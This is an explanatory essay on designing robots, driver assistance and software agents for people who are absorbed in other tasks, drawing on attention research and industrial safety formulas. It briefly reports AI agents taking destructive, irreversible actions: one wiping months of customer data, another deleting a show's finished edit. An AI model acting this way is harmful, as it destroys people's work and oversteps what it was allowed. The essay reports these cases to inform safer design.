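# Designing AI behavior for people who cannot attend to it

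## What changes when the person beside an AI system is busy with something else?

Many AI systems now work next to people who are busy with something else. Robot arms work beside them at workbenches and operating tables, driver-assistance software steers their cars, and software agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code) change their files while they are out of the room. Human factors, the field that studies how people and machines share a job, has long dealt with operators whose duty is to watch an automatic system. People with a demanding task of their own differ from these operators because they may have no attention to spare for the system, even when it is a few centimeters away or about to delete their files.

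A surgeon is halfway through a suture when a robotic arm beside the table starts to swing the camera it holds toward a new angle. The surgeon is watching the needle and has instruments in both hands.

A child is playing chess against a robot arm. The arm has lifted a captured piece and is still moving when the child, who has already seen a good reply, reaches across the board.

A driver on the highway is reading something on a phone while the car steers itself and holds its speed. Another car is stopped in the lane ahead.

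While a programmer is in a meeting, a software agent forty minutes into a job reaches a command that would erase a database.

The designers of these four systems probably all assumed that the person would see what the machine was doing, understand it, and correct it in time. This assumption is written down for cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes of Ford cars in hands-free mode, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* describes how the software in such systems steers and controls speed while the driver does the rest, including detecting hazards. CNN (2026) reported that in both crashes neither the driver nor the automation braked or tried to steer around the stopped vehicles. For the chess robot, the assumption became clear only after its arm broke a seven-year-old's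 finger in Moscow and an official said the boy had "violated" safety rules by moving too soon, according to the Irish Examiner's *'This is of course bad'*.

With software, the person may be nowhere near. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent runs for a median of about 45 seconds before it stops, which is short enough to watch. But the longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people are likely to watch a screen for that long. Damage can also happen too fast for watching to help. The journalist Baba Aissa recounts in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) that the founder of PocketOS said in April 2026 that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds.

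### Who has agreed to watch

A *counterpart* is a person who works, plays, drives or walks beside an AI system, whether or not that person is its user. Counterparts have at least four possible roles. A supervisor directs or oversees the system. A co-worker has a separate task in the same space. An opponent plays against the system and has good reason to move quickly and unpredictably. A bystander is just nearby.

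Robotics researchers make similar distinctions. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, recorded more than 10,000 demonstrations of robot arms working with a person present, and sorted them by whether the person was a supervisor, a co-worker or a collaborator (someone who shares a single task with the robot, such as a handover). When they tested robots on these tasks, the typical failure with a supervisor was misreading or ignoring a pointing gesture, while with a co-worker it was colliding with the person. That makes sense, since a supervisor is signaling to the robot, while a co-worker is focused on their own job and reaches wherever it requires.

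Only the supervisor, of the four, has agreed to watch. A driver may have agreed just by pressing a button, and even a sincere agreement is hard to keep. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and cockpits, cites experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Bainbridge concludes that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible". The supervisor at least knows that the duty exists. The others never took it on, yet they can be the ones harmed. In Philadelphia, the driver of the Ford had minor injuries, and the two people in the stationary cars died.

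Roles also change from minute to minute. The surgeon supervises the camera arm between stitches but works alongside it while stitching. A design that fixes the surgeon's role at installation will be wrong for part of every operation.

### Unaware, unable or unwilling

A person's *attention state* is whether they are currently aware of the system and able to respond to it. People fail to respond for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

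Some people who are busy with another task don't notice what the system beside them is doing. *Attention Aware Systems* (Roda and Thomas, 2006) reviews a theory that people shut out irrelevant information only when their main task uses up all their perceptual capacity. Suturing might well do that to a surgeon, who would then not see the system's arm moving in plain view.

Some people are aware of what an AI system is doing but cannot respond. A surgeon may hear a tone and know what it means, but be unable to let go of the needle. People may also be unable to respond because they don't yet know enough about the situation. Bainbridge notes that plant operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, a programmer who opens a laptop after a meeting is aware of the agent at once, but needs time to work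 out what it has done and whether its next step is a mistake.

And some people choose not to respond. The programmer may see the notification and decide to finish the meeting first. This can be sensible, but it can also be *over-reliance*, which means paying less attention than a task requires because one trusts the system to make up the difference.

In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor makes a similar division for computer security, distinguishing people who do not understand when or how to act, people who are not capable of acting well, and people who lack the motivation. Cranor adds that the person must first notice the message and pay attention to it long enough to take it in. Designers easily overlook this step because the message did appear on the screen and the system's logs show no failure.

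Real cases seldom have a single cause. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB named alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. It traced the distraction to over-reliance on the automation. A louder alarm might have reached a driver who was reading, but it would have been less effective for one impaired by alcohol, and it would not have changed a habit of trust that presumably began on earlier drives.

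### Defensive behavior and its four families

*Defensive behavior* is what a system does to keep a person safe without needing them to notice it or respond to it. The idea is similar to defensive driving, in which a driver leaves room for other people's mistakes. A rough test is whether the outcome would still be acceptable if the person did not react. The advantage of defensive behavior is that it gives people the same protection whether they are unaware, unable to react or unwilling to.

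Designers can respond in four ways. They can make harm physically impossible by keeping the machine too far away, too slow or too weak to cause it. They can have the machine adapt to the person's attention, so that a car, for example, brakes earlier when the driver's eyes are off the road. They can have it call for attention with a sound, light, vibration or question. Or they can have it wait and keep its actions reversible, so that the person can later correct anything they missed.

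Calling for attention does not fit neatly in this list, because it depends on somebody noticing the call. It counts as defensive only when the system also has a *fallback action*, something safe it does if nobody answers, such as stopping the car or pausing the task. Without one, the system leaves the problem to a person who may not be able to deal with it.

The other families have drawbacks too. Cranor, who would keep people out of the loop wherever possible, grants that a fully automatic safeguard can be too restrictive, too expensive or too slow, and that some judgments depend on context only a person has. Waiting seems to have smaller drawbacks, at least in software. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public programming interface appear to be irreversible. The figure is rough because the company's own model classified the actions, but if it is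 even close, an agent could stop before every irreversible step and hardly slow down. Those steps can do serious harm despite being rare. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, destroying months of work.

### A worker at a bench

For example, a worker at an assembly bench might be fitting small connectors into a housing, eyes down, with both hands busy and hearing protection on. About every forty seconds, a robot arm fetches parts from a rack and sets them in a tray by the worker's left hand. The worker is the arm's co-worker and isn't paid to watch it, and watching it would leave little time to fit connectors.

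The simplest protection for this worker is a rule about speed. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) sets out a common version. The arm moves at its normal speed while the shared area is empty and drops to a fraction of that speed once a person enters, so that

actual speed = *s*(*x*ᵣ, *x*ₕ) × normal speed,

where *x*ᵣ is the state of the robot, *x*ₕ is the state of the person, and *s* is the scaling factor. In common implementations *s* depends on how far apart the two are and how fast they are closing, or simply takes a fixed value for each zone of the floor. Where the worker is looking does not come into it, and that is the great merit of the rule. The drawback is lost time, since a worker who never leaves the bench keeps the arm slow all day. The paper's proposal is to have the robot choose its next task so that the slowdown rarely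 applies. At the bench, the arm might restock the far end of the rack while the worker's hand is in the tray.

An adapting arm would go further and treat some workers differently from others. Washington State University's *Robot planning tool accounts for human carelessness* describes an algorithm, written by a team under the engineer Mehdi Hosseinzadeh, that estimates how careless each worker is, partly from how often that worker ignores or misses a safety alert. It then rearranges the robot's tasks to keep it out of that worker's way. In simulations of a packaging line with four people and an assembly line with two, the algorithm improved safety by up to about 80% and efficiency by up to about 38% over existing methods, though these are best cases and the people were simulated. "Careless" is an unfortunate word for this behavior, because the worker at the bench may be doing the job well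 and miss every alert because the connectors need full attention.

The arm could also chime before each delivery, or hold the part at the edge of the tray until the hand has gone. Song and colleagues built something like this waiting behavior into their training data. Whenever a collision was close, the person steering the robot immediately pulled its arms back, so that giving way became the robot's default. The two models they trained on these recordings did better than versions trained without a person in the scene, and the gains were largest on the co-worker tasks.

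### Why a record of safety can mislead

An attentive person helps prevent accidents in ways that nobody records. When a worker sees a robot arm come in at a bad angle, pulls back a hand, and carries on, the system logs a successful delivery.

An attentive worker can hide how dangerous a robot arm is by dodging it. To use invented figures, suppose the arm makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 deliveries, and an attentive worker dodges 99 of every 100. Contact then happens once in 100,000 deliveries, or about once in 139 eight-hour shifts at 720 deliveries per shift. If the worker is absorbed in something else and dodges only half, contact happens once in 2,000 deliveries, or about every third shift, which is fifty times the risk with no change in the robot.

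A test with attentive people measures the person and the AI system together, so the result may not hold when the person is distracted. The experiments by Song and colleagues share this weakness to some degree. The same person stood beside the robot in all the trials, 20 for each combination of task, model and training data, and followed a set protocol, unlike a worker absorbed in working with connectors. Most robot training data is even less representative because, as Song and colleagues point out, developers usually collect it with no person in the scene. A robot cannot learn from such data to pause for a reaching hand.

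The gap is wider than calculated for two more reasons. People are most absorbed when their own task is most delicate, which is often when a knock would do the most harm. They also learn to look away from a system that works well. Bainbridge described a related problem in process control, where an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so "camouflage" it until the fault is beyond control. Someone who glances up occasionally sees nothing wrong until very late.

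### Why constant warnings do not close the gap

If the system stays as it is and warns the person every time, it will give too many warnings. At the bench it would chime 720 times a shift, and nearly all the chimes would be *nuisance interventions*, which are warnings, stops or questions that the situation did not call for. People stop noticing such signals as they get used to them, which is called habituation. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* describes computer users who strongly tend to ignore all security messages after seeing too many. In a study for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped in among routine approval prompts.

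Cranor warns that habituation to frequent alerts about small hazards may lead people to ignore similar alerts about severe ones. A worker who hears a chime for every harmless delivery could therefore ignore the same chime when it matters. Quieter signals can go unnoticed. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the lock icon that marks a protected connection. Adding more signals doesn't solve the problem either. Bainbridge writes that a proliferation of flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help".

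A warning also does harm when it works, because it interrupts what the person is doing. Researchers call the resulting lost time, errors and strain the *interruption cost*. If a warning makes a surgeon look away from the needle in the middle of a stitch, this harm could easily exceed the danger that the warning was about.

Alarms are still useful. Bainbridge insists on them because people cannot watch for rare events unaided, and Cranor thinks an insistent warning may be right when the hazard is severe and the person must act. But Cranor also reports that specialists in warning design consider warnings a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot fully remove. For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge argues that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure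 are unacceptable.

Cranor recalls that early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they found. By the time Cranor was writing, many repaired or quarantined the infected file without asking, so the user could carry on with what they were doing.

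## How much can a person absorbed in a task notice?

Psychologists use the term *inattentional blindness* for failing to notice something in plain view because attention is on another task. To measure how often this happens, they usually give someone an absorbing task, make something unexpected happen, and then ask what the person noticed. Depending on the experiment, from one person in ten to more than nine in ten miss the event, and a designer can influence some of the causes of this variation.

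### Missing what is in plain view

*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports the best-known experiment. Viewers watched a 75-second video in which a team in white and a team in black each passed a basketball, and they counted the passes of one team. Partway through, a woman walked among the players for five seconds, either in a gorilla suit or carrying an open umbrella. Of the 192 viewers in the final analysis, 46% did not notice her. Half the viewers had watched a version made of see-through films laid on top of one another, which is harder to follow, but even with ordinary film a third missed her. She was not hard to spot, since in an earlier version by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, people who watched without counting always saw the woman with the umbrella.

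Viewers missed more when the counting was harder. Of those who kept separate tallies of bounced and thrown passes, 45% noticed the woman, compared with 64% of those who kept a single tally. Appearance also mattered. Of the viewers following the team in black, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those following the team in white.

An unexpected object's appearance can greatly affect whether people notice it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) describes five experiments with over 25,000 people, the largest set so far. In one, people counted how often either the black or the white squares bounced off the edges of a frame. About 29% missed an unexpected shape in the color they were following, and about 87% missed one in the color they were ignoring. Similarly, a worker who has learned to ignore gray shelving may be more likely to miss a gray robot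 arm in front of it, though none of these experiments involved a robot.

Experience does not remove the problem. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a 2013 experiment in which Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 missed it. All 25 people without medical training also missed it, and they were worse at finding nodules. In another experiment, 33 of 50 radiologists searching scans for lung nodules did not report a large breast mass that the scans also showed. Unlike the gorilla, which a radiologist may be right to ignore, the mass had medical meaning. The more experienced radiologists reportedly did no better.

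Experience may change which surprises people notice. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. They think this reflects the analysts' skill at filtering out irrelevant detail. But in a simulated traffic stop, about 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with only 33% of experienced officers. The results may differ because officers learn to look for guns at traffic stops, whereas analysts don't learn to look for gorillas in fingerprints. If so, a surgeon's training should help them notice surprises inside the patient, but not a robot arm swinging in from the side.

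Employers probably cannot solve this problem by hiring smarter people. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled results from 38 articles and found little connection between people's scores on standard tests of cognitive ability and whether they noticed an unexpected object.

### Looking without seeing

Drew, Võ and Wolfe also recorded where the radiologists looked. More than half of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

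Earlier experiments by Arien Mack and Irvin Rock had similar results. People judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on one trial an extra shape appeared. When the cross was where people were looking and the shape was slightly to one side, about 25% missed the shape. When the positions were reversed, so that people were looking directly at the shape, about 75% missed it. Simons and Chabris suggest that people may suppress whatever is at the center of their gaze while they attend to something beside it. They also mention a flight-simulator study in which the windshield showed flight data on top of the view outside. Some pilots tried to land without noticing another plane blocking their path.

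People absorbed in a task can still notice things more easily when they are close to the work. In a study that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and surgical trainees watched a video of an operation, and some had to count the movements of two instruments. About 90% noticed a stray suture in the center of the picture, whether or not they were counting. Of those who were just watching, 47% noticed a swab at the edge, compared with only 8% of those who were counting.

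Detecting with a camera that a worker is looking at a robot arm doesn't show that the worker has noticed it, because they may be thinking about the next connector.

### Missed alarms

Sound can alert someone whose eyes are busy. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* notes that pilots can hear an alert without moving their head or eyes, and that they react faster to it than to a visual one. But people miss clearly audible sounds when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional deafness.

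James Macdonald and Nilli Lavie showed in 2011 that people absorbed in a difficult visual task can miss a sound. Participants looked at a cross on a screen. Some had the easy task of judging its color, and others had to judge a slight difference in the length of its arms. On the last trial, a tone sounded along with the cross. According to *The unnoticed zoo*, 21 of 28 people reported the tone when the task was easy, and only seven when it was hard.

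Pilots absorbed in a difficult landing can miss an alarm. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), the Toulouse researcher Frédéric Dehais and colleagues had 28 pilots make two landings in a simulator. A landing gear alarm sounded during both, and one landing also involved windshear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind. All the pilots noticed the alarm in calm air, but 11 (39%) did not report it or react properly in windshear. Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014), a news report on the same study, adds that some pilots tried to land with the gear still up.

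Pilots miss more sounds as flying gets harder. In *Auditory alarm misperception in the cockpit*, Dehais, Roy and colleagues (2016) had a pilot respond to tones during simpler and harder flying. The pilot missed none while the autopilot flew, more than a third during a manual night landing, and over half during a night landing with an engine fire and smoke in the cockpit. They tested only that one pilot, but *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* reports that 13 pilots in a moving simulator missed a similar share of alarms, 57.7%, in the difficult condition.

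*Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment done in flight, because simulators lack real danger. Thirteen pilots and student pilots flew a small plane for about an hour while an instructor gave them unexpected diversions and simulated engine failures. They heard a chirp every two to five seconds, and one chirp in five was an "alarm" that they had to answer by pressing a button on the control stick. They had practiced and knew to expect the alarms, but still missed 38% of them on average. Individual pilots missed between about 16% and 65%. The true average for pilots may be somewhat lower, because the researchers left out five people for reasons that included missing too few alarms to analyze.

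Callan and colleagues recorded the pilots' brain activity and found a weaker response to missed alarms within about a tenth of a second, which is probably too early for the pilots to have decided to ignore them. In *Neural signature of inattentional deafness*, brain scans of people flying a simulated air race also suggest that they missed alarms because they were overloaded. Some of the brain regions that were more active when people missed an alarm were also more active when they missed a gate on the course. People who have had many false alarms also come to distrust the system, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. At a workplace with many false alarms, this distrust would presumably add to the misses.

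### Does it help to use another sense?

Two theories of attention disagree about how much a designer gains by replacing a lamp with a chime or a vibration.

*Load theory* is the idea behind the earlier example of a surgeon whose suturing leaves no perceptual capacity for the robot arm. Lavie developed it with Yehoshua Tsal in the 1990s to settle a dispute about when people filter out irrelevant things. As Roda and Thomas explain, some psychologists thought this happens early, before people recognize the things, because perception has a limited capacity. Others thought that people recognize everything automatically and select only afterward. Lavie and Tsal accepted that capacity is limited, but argued that people cannot choose to leave any of it unused. The main task gets what it needs first, and the rest goes automatically to other things, relevant or not.

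Oddly, this means an easy task makes people more distractible. Lavie tested this by asking people to identify a letter while another letter appeared off to the side. They noticed the distracting letter when the target stood alone, but not when the target was among five other letters.

Load theory's prediction about a chime depends on whether hearing and sight share the same capacity. If they do, someone whose visual task uses all of it will miss the chime as well as the lamp, and presumably a vibration too.

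*Multiple resource theory*, which the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed in the 1980s, assumes that people have several pools of capacity instead of one. Wickens distinguished tasks by the sense they use, by whether they involve spatial or verbal information, and by whether they require perceiving and thinking or acting. The theory predicts that two tasks will interfere more when their total demand is higher and when their needs overlap more. A worker fitting connectors uses sight, spatial judgment and both hands. A warning lamp competes with this work for sight, so a chime or a vibration at the wrist should get through more easily. But if the worker has to press a button in response, that competes for the hands however the warning arrived.

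The evidence supports parts of both theories. Pilots' faster reactions to sound support Wickens's theory. But *Load-induced inattentional deafness* (Raveh and Lavie, 2014) reports four experiments in which a harder visual search made people worse at detecting a tone. This held even when people fully expected the tone, because it came on half of all trials, and when they answered about the tone first, which gave them less time to forget it. In a 2016 experiment by Sandra Murphy and Polly Dalton, a harder visual search also made people less sensitive to a vibration on the hand. The evidence is less clear when the main task is also a listening task. In four such experiments, Murphy, Dalton and a colleague found no effect of load on whether people noticed an unexpected sound.

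A different sense is therefore worth using, but some people will still miss the signal.

### Slow second responses and long watches

Even a person who notices a warning may be slow to act on it. When two signals each require a response and come close together, people answer the second one late. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that people can perceive two things at once, and can move while thinking, but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that each response takes a time *p* to perceive the signal, *c* to choose what to do and *m* to move, and that the second signal comes a time *d* after the first. Then

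response time to the second signal = max(*p*₂, *p*₁ + *c*₁ − *d*) + *c*₂ + *m*₂.

Suppose, for illustration, that perceiving a signal takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and moving takes 100, so that either response alone takes 400. If the second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first, the response to it takes 550, because the person has to finish the first choice before starting the second. With a gap of 200 milliseconds or more, the delay disappears. On the same model, a surgeon who needs two seconds to decide where to put a stitch could be delayed in responding to a warning for most of that time. Changing the warning from a light to a sound would not help much, since the delay comes from choosing, not from seeing or hearing.

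People who have too little to do also miss things. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. This is the vigilance decline behind Bainbridge's warning about monitoring automatic systems. Psychologists still disagree about its cause. Some think sustained attention uses up a limited supply of effort. Others think the mind wanders because the task is dull. People may also become less willing to report a doubtful signal once they have learned how rare signals are.

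Someone whose only job is to watch a robot becomes less reliable as the hours pass. Giving them a second task to keep them alert may not solve this, because someone with demanding work of their own may be an unreliable watcher from the start.

### People walking with phones

Phones have made absorbed people common in public places. Tadano, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*, cite observational studies in which 12% to 45% of pedestrians were distracted. The range is probably wide because the studies covered different places and defined distraction differently. In a hospital corridor used by 200 people an hour, these rates would mean 24 to 90 distracted people.

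Phone use changes people's walking speed and stride length, and makes them significantly slower to respond to changes around them. A robot that predicts paths from how attentive people walk may therefore predict phone users' paths less accurately, and it also has to allow for their slower reactions. In one study, many pedestrians did not notice a clown riding a unicycle near their path, especially if they were talking on a phone.

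Texting while walking raises the rate of collisions and near-misses only moderately, according to research that Tadano and colleagues cite, but other pedestrians probably prevent many collisions by stepping aside. A robot that relies on the person with the phone to make way does not provide that protection.

### Do laboratory surprises exaggerate?

A skeptic might say that the gorilla experiments tell us little about whether workers will notice what a robot does. The surprise in these experiments is absurd, it comes without warning, and missing it does no harm, whereas a worker knows that the robot arm is there.

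Another doubt concerns what people report. Someone who glimpsed something odd may say "no" because they are unsure of it, or because they do not want to seem inattentive to their task. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* tests this by also asking people who saw nothing unusual, which makes it possible to separate how well people detect things from how willing they are to say so. If *H* is the share who say "yes" when something was there, *F* is the share who say "yes" when nothing was, and *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, then

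sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and bias *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

In an experiment with bright orange or green shapes, the hit rate *H* was 71% and the false-alarm rate *F* was about 7%. These rates give a sensitivity of about 2.0 and a bias of about 0.45, where a positive bias means that people lean toward saying "no".

Some people who said they noticed nothing had in fact seen something. In an experiment with a red line that flashed for a fifth of a second, about 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, yet 63.6% of them correctly said which side it had been on, when guessing would give 50%. If each of them either knew the answer or guessed, about 27% of them knew, and the real miss rate was closer to 21%. People who denied noticing the orange and green shapes, which moved across the screen for five seconds, showed much less awareness of them. Their sensitivities of 0.12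 for color and 0.23 for shape correspond to about 52% and 55% correct for someone with no bias. Some people therefore do underreport what they see, but correcting for this changes the miss rates only modestly. It is also unclear whether such slight awareness would make anyone act, for example by pulling back a hand.

The results from realistic settings are mixed. Joggers who were counting how often the runner ahead touched their head often failed to notice a staged fistfight beside the route. The police officers who missed the gun were practicing their own job, and at a real traffic stop a gun like that could have killed them. But people do notice some dangers. In a study described in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Only 10% missed a child running toward the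 road, while over half missed a person standing close to it. Since these people were looking for hazards, someone absorbed in a different task would presumably do worse.

Hults and colleagues criticize the medical evidence because many of the studies had few participants, or used several surprises in a row, so that anyone who spotted the first would be looking for the next. Hults and colleagues reserve the term inattentional blindness for completely unexpected events. Most encounters between a worker and a familiar robot would not meet that definition, because the worker is dividing attention between two things they know about. That should make the robot easier to notice, so workers probably miss its routine movements less often than the gorilla figures suggest. However, the pilots in the air had been told about the alarm and still missed it more than a third of the time, and a robot's most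 dangerous movement may be one that the worker has never seen before.

### Figures to design for

A designer should assume that a third to a half of busy people will miss a visible event that nobody expects, and that more will miss it if it looks like things they have learned to ignore. For an alarm during demanding work, it is reasonable to assume that 40% to 60% will miss it. These figures come from a few tasks, mostly counting and flying, and may not apply exactly to work at a workbench.

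The pilots in real flight who did respond took 0.79 seconds on average, and the slowest pilot averaged 0.95 seconds. A robot arm moving at half a meter per second travels about 40 centimeters in 0.79 seconds. These response times are close to a best case, because the pilots had only one response to make and the button was already under their hand. Drivers who have to assess the traffic before they take back control of the car need longer.

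Giving people more time to respond helps only if they noticed the signal. Callan and colleagues counted any response after two seconds as a miss, but the average pilot responded late to only three or four of nearly 70 missed alarms and did not respond to the rest at all. Each alarm lasted only a tenth of a second, so one that continues until somebody answers would probably be noticed more often. Designers also cannot rely on people to know how much they miss, since the pilots' estimates of their own performance were off by about 13 percentage points on average.

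A second warning helps less than one would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. If people miss a light 40% of the time and a chime 40% of the time, and the misses are independent, they miss both only 16% of the time. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the same difficult moment can make a person miss both. In the worst case, people miss the chime whenever they miss the light, so they still miss both 40% of the time and the second warning adds nothing.

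Suppose again that the arm at the assembly bench makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 deliveries, but now sounds an alarm each time. If the worker misses 40% of the alarms, one dangerous movement goes unnoticed every 2,500 deliveries, or about every three and a half shifts.

Letting people hear an alarm beforehand, while they have little else to do, is an easy way to help more of them notice it later. Université Laval reports that only 36% of pilots noticed the landing-gear alarm when the windshear landing came first, but 79% did when they had already heard it in calm air.

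## How should a machine move if it assumes that nobody is watching it?

Industrial robot safety mostly avoids the problem of missed alarms, because it does not require workers to notice anything. Its main method is *speed and separation monitoring*, which slows or stops a robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. Engineers calculate it from how fast the person could move, how fast the robot is moving and how quickly the robot can stop. Like the simple speed rule at the assembly bench, this method works the same wherever the person is looking.

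### Calculating the distance

The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, give it as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is how far the person can travel while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels while reacting, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C, the intrusion distance, allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

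Unless sensors measure the person's speed, designers usually assume that the person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 meters per second, a brisk pace, and never slows down, steps aside or pulls back a hand.

At the assembly bench, suppose that the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to stop at constant deceleration, and that C, Z_d and Z_r add up to 0.16 m. An arm that brakes evenly covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed, so

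S = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.1 + ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.16 = 1.05 m.

At 0.25 m/s, with the same deceleration, the arm stops in 0.075 seconds and the distance falls to about 0.47 m.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (S_h) | 64 cm | 28 cm |
| Robot's movement before braking (S_r) | 10 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Robot's movement while braking (S_s) | 15 cm | 0.9 cm |
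| Fixed allowances (C + Z_d + Z_r) | 16 cm | 16 cm |
| Total | 105 cm | about 47 cm |

The person's movement makes up most of the distance at either speed. Slowing the arm cuts the distance the person covers by more than half, because the arm stops sooner and the person has less time to approach.

The distance the arm must keep depends heavily on how fast the designer assumes the person can move. Bricher and Müller use 2.0 m/s for distances under half a meter, where a reaching hand matters more than a walking body. At that speed, the bench arm moving at full speed would need 1.21 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 m/s, because the workspace is small. If the arm in that experiment brakes evenly, it needs about 0.35 m, compared with 0.53 m at the usual 1.6 m/s. Assuming 0.8 m/s is safe only if nobody there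 can move faster, and a worker grabbing at a dropped connector might well do so.

Reaction time matters too, and AI can lengthen it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the time for sensing, perception, running the AI model, communication and starting the motors' response. At the bench, where the person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the separation needed. A more accurate but slower vision model could therefore make the arm less safe unless the designer also increases that distance.

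### Why slowing early avoids stopping

The same formula gives the highest safe speed at each distance. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, write it as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² − 2a(C − S)) − a T_r − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, *a* is the arm's deceleration, T_r is its reaction time, S is the current distance and C now stands for all the fixed allowances together. The bench arm, which decelerates at 3.3 m/s², may move at 1.0 m/s when the worker is 1.05 m away, at 0.70 m/s when the worker is 80 cm away and at 0.43 m/s at 60 cm. It has to be still at 32 cm.

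An arm with only two settings, full speed and stop, would have to stop whenever the worker came within 1.05 m. An arm that slows gradually can keep working until the worker is within a third of that distance. If the worker leans in to 0.8 m, the gradual arm slows by 30%, while the two-setting arm would stop until the worker leaned back.

Factories often use a simpler version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) studied installations where a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. Safety assessors can easily understand this rule.

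Slowing down does not fully solve the problem at the bench, because the tray is right beside the worker's left hand. Under this rule the arm cannot come within 32 cm of the hand, however slowly it moves. The arm would have to wait for the hand to move away, or the designer would have to ensure that touching the hand does no harm.

### When the machine may touch the person

*Power and force limiting* permits contact but caps its force and pressure below injury limits. Designers turn the force limit into a speed limit with a simple energy calculation. When an arm hits a hand, the hand acts roughly like a spring, and the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. Setting the two energies equal gives

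v_max = F_max / √(kμ), with μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R),

where F_max is the force limit for that part of the body, *k* is its stiffness, m_H is its effective mass and m_R is the effective mass of the robot.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the force limit is 200 newtons, the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per meter, the hand weighs 0.6 kg and the moving part of the arm weighs 5 kg. The arm may then touch the hand at up to about 1.2 m/s. If the hand is resting against the tray and cannot give way, it behaves like a much heavier object, and the speed limit falls to about 0.4 m/s. An arm that keeps pushing could also crush a trapped hand after the first impact, so the designer has to limit its steady force as well.

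Padding softens the contact, and cutting the stiffness to a quarter doubles the permitted speed. The shape of the tool matters because pressure is force divided by area. A force of 200 newtons spread over 4 square centimeters is a firm push, but the same force on the corner of a metal part could break the skin. Yang and colleagues treat the formula as a first estimate that does not replace contact tests on the actual robot and tool.

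Like the separation distance, these limits protect a worker who never sees the arm coming. But they limit only injury, and a bump that is harmless to someone fitting connectors could be disastrous for someone holding a scalpel.

Many machines are also too strong or too poorly equipped for this method. Bricher and Müller note that most heavy industrial robots lack the sensors to limit their force. Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI alleged that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

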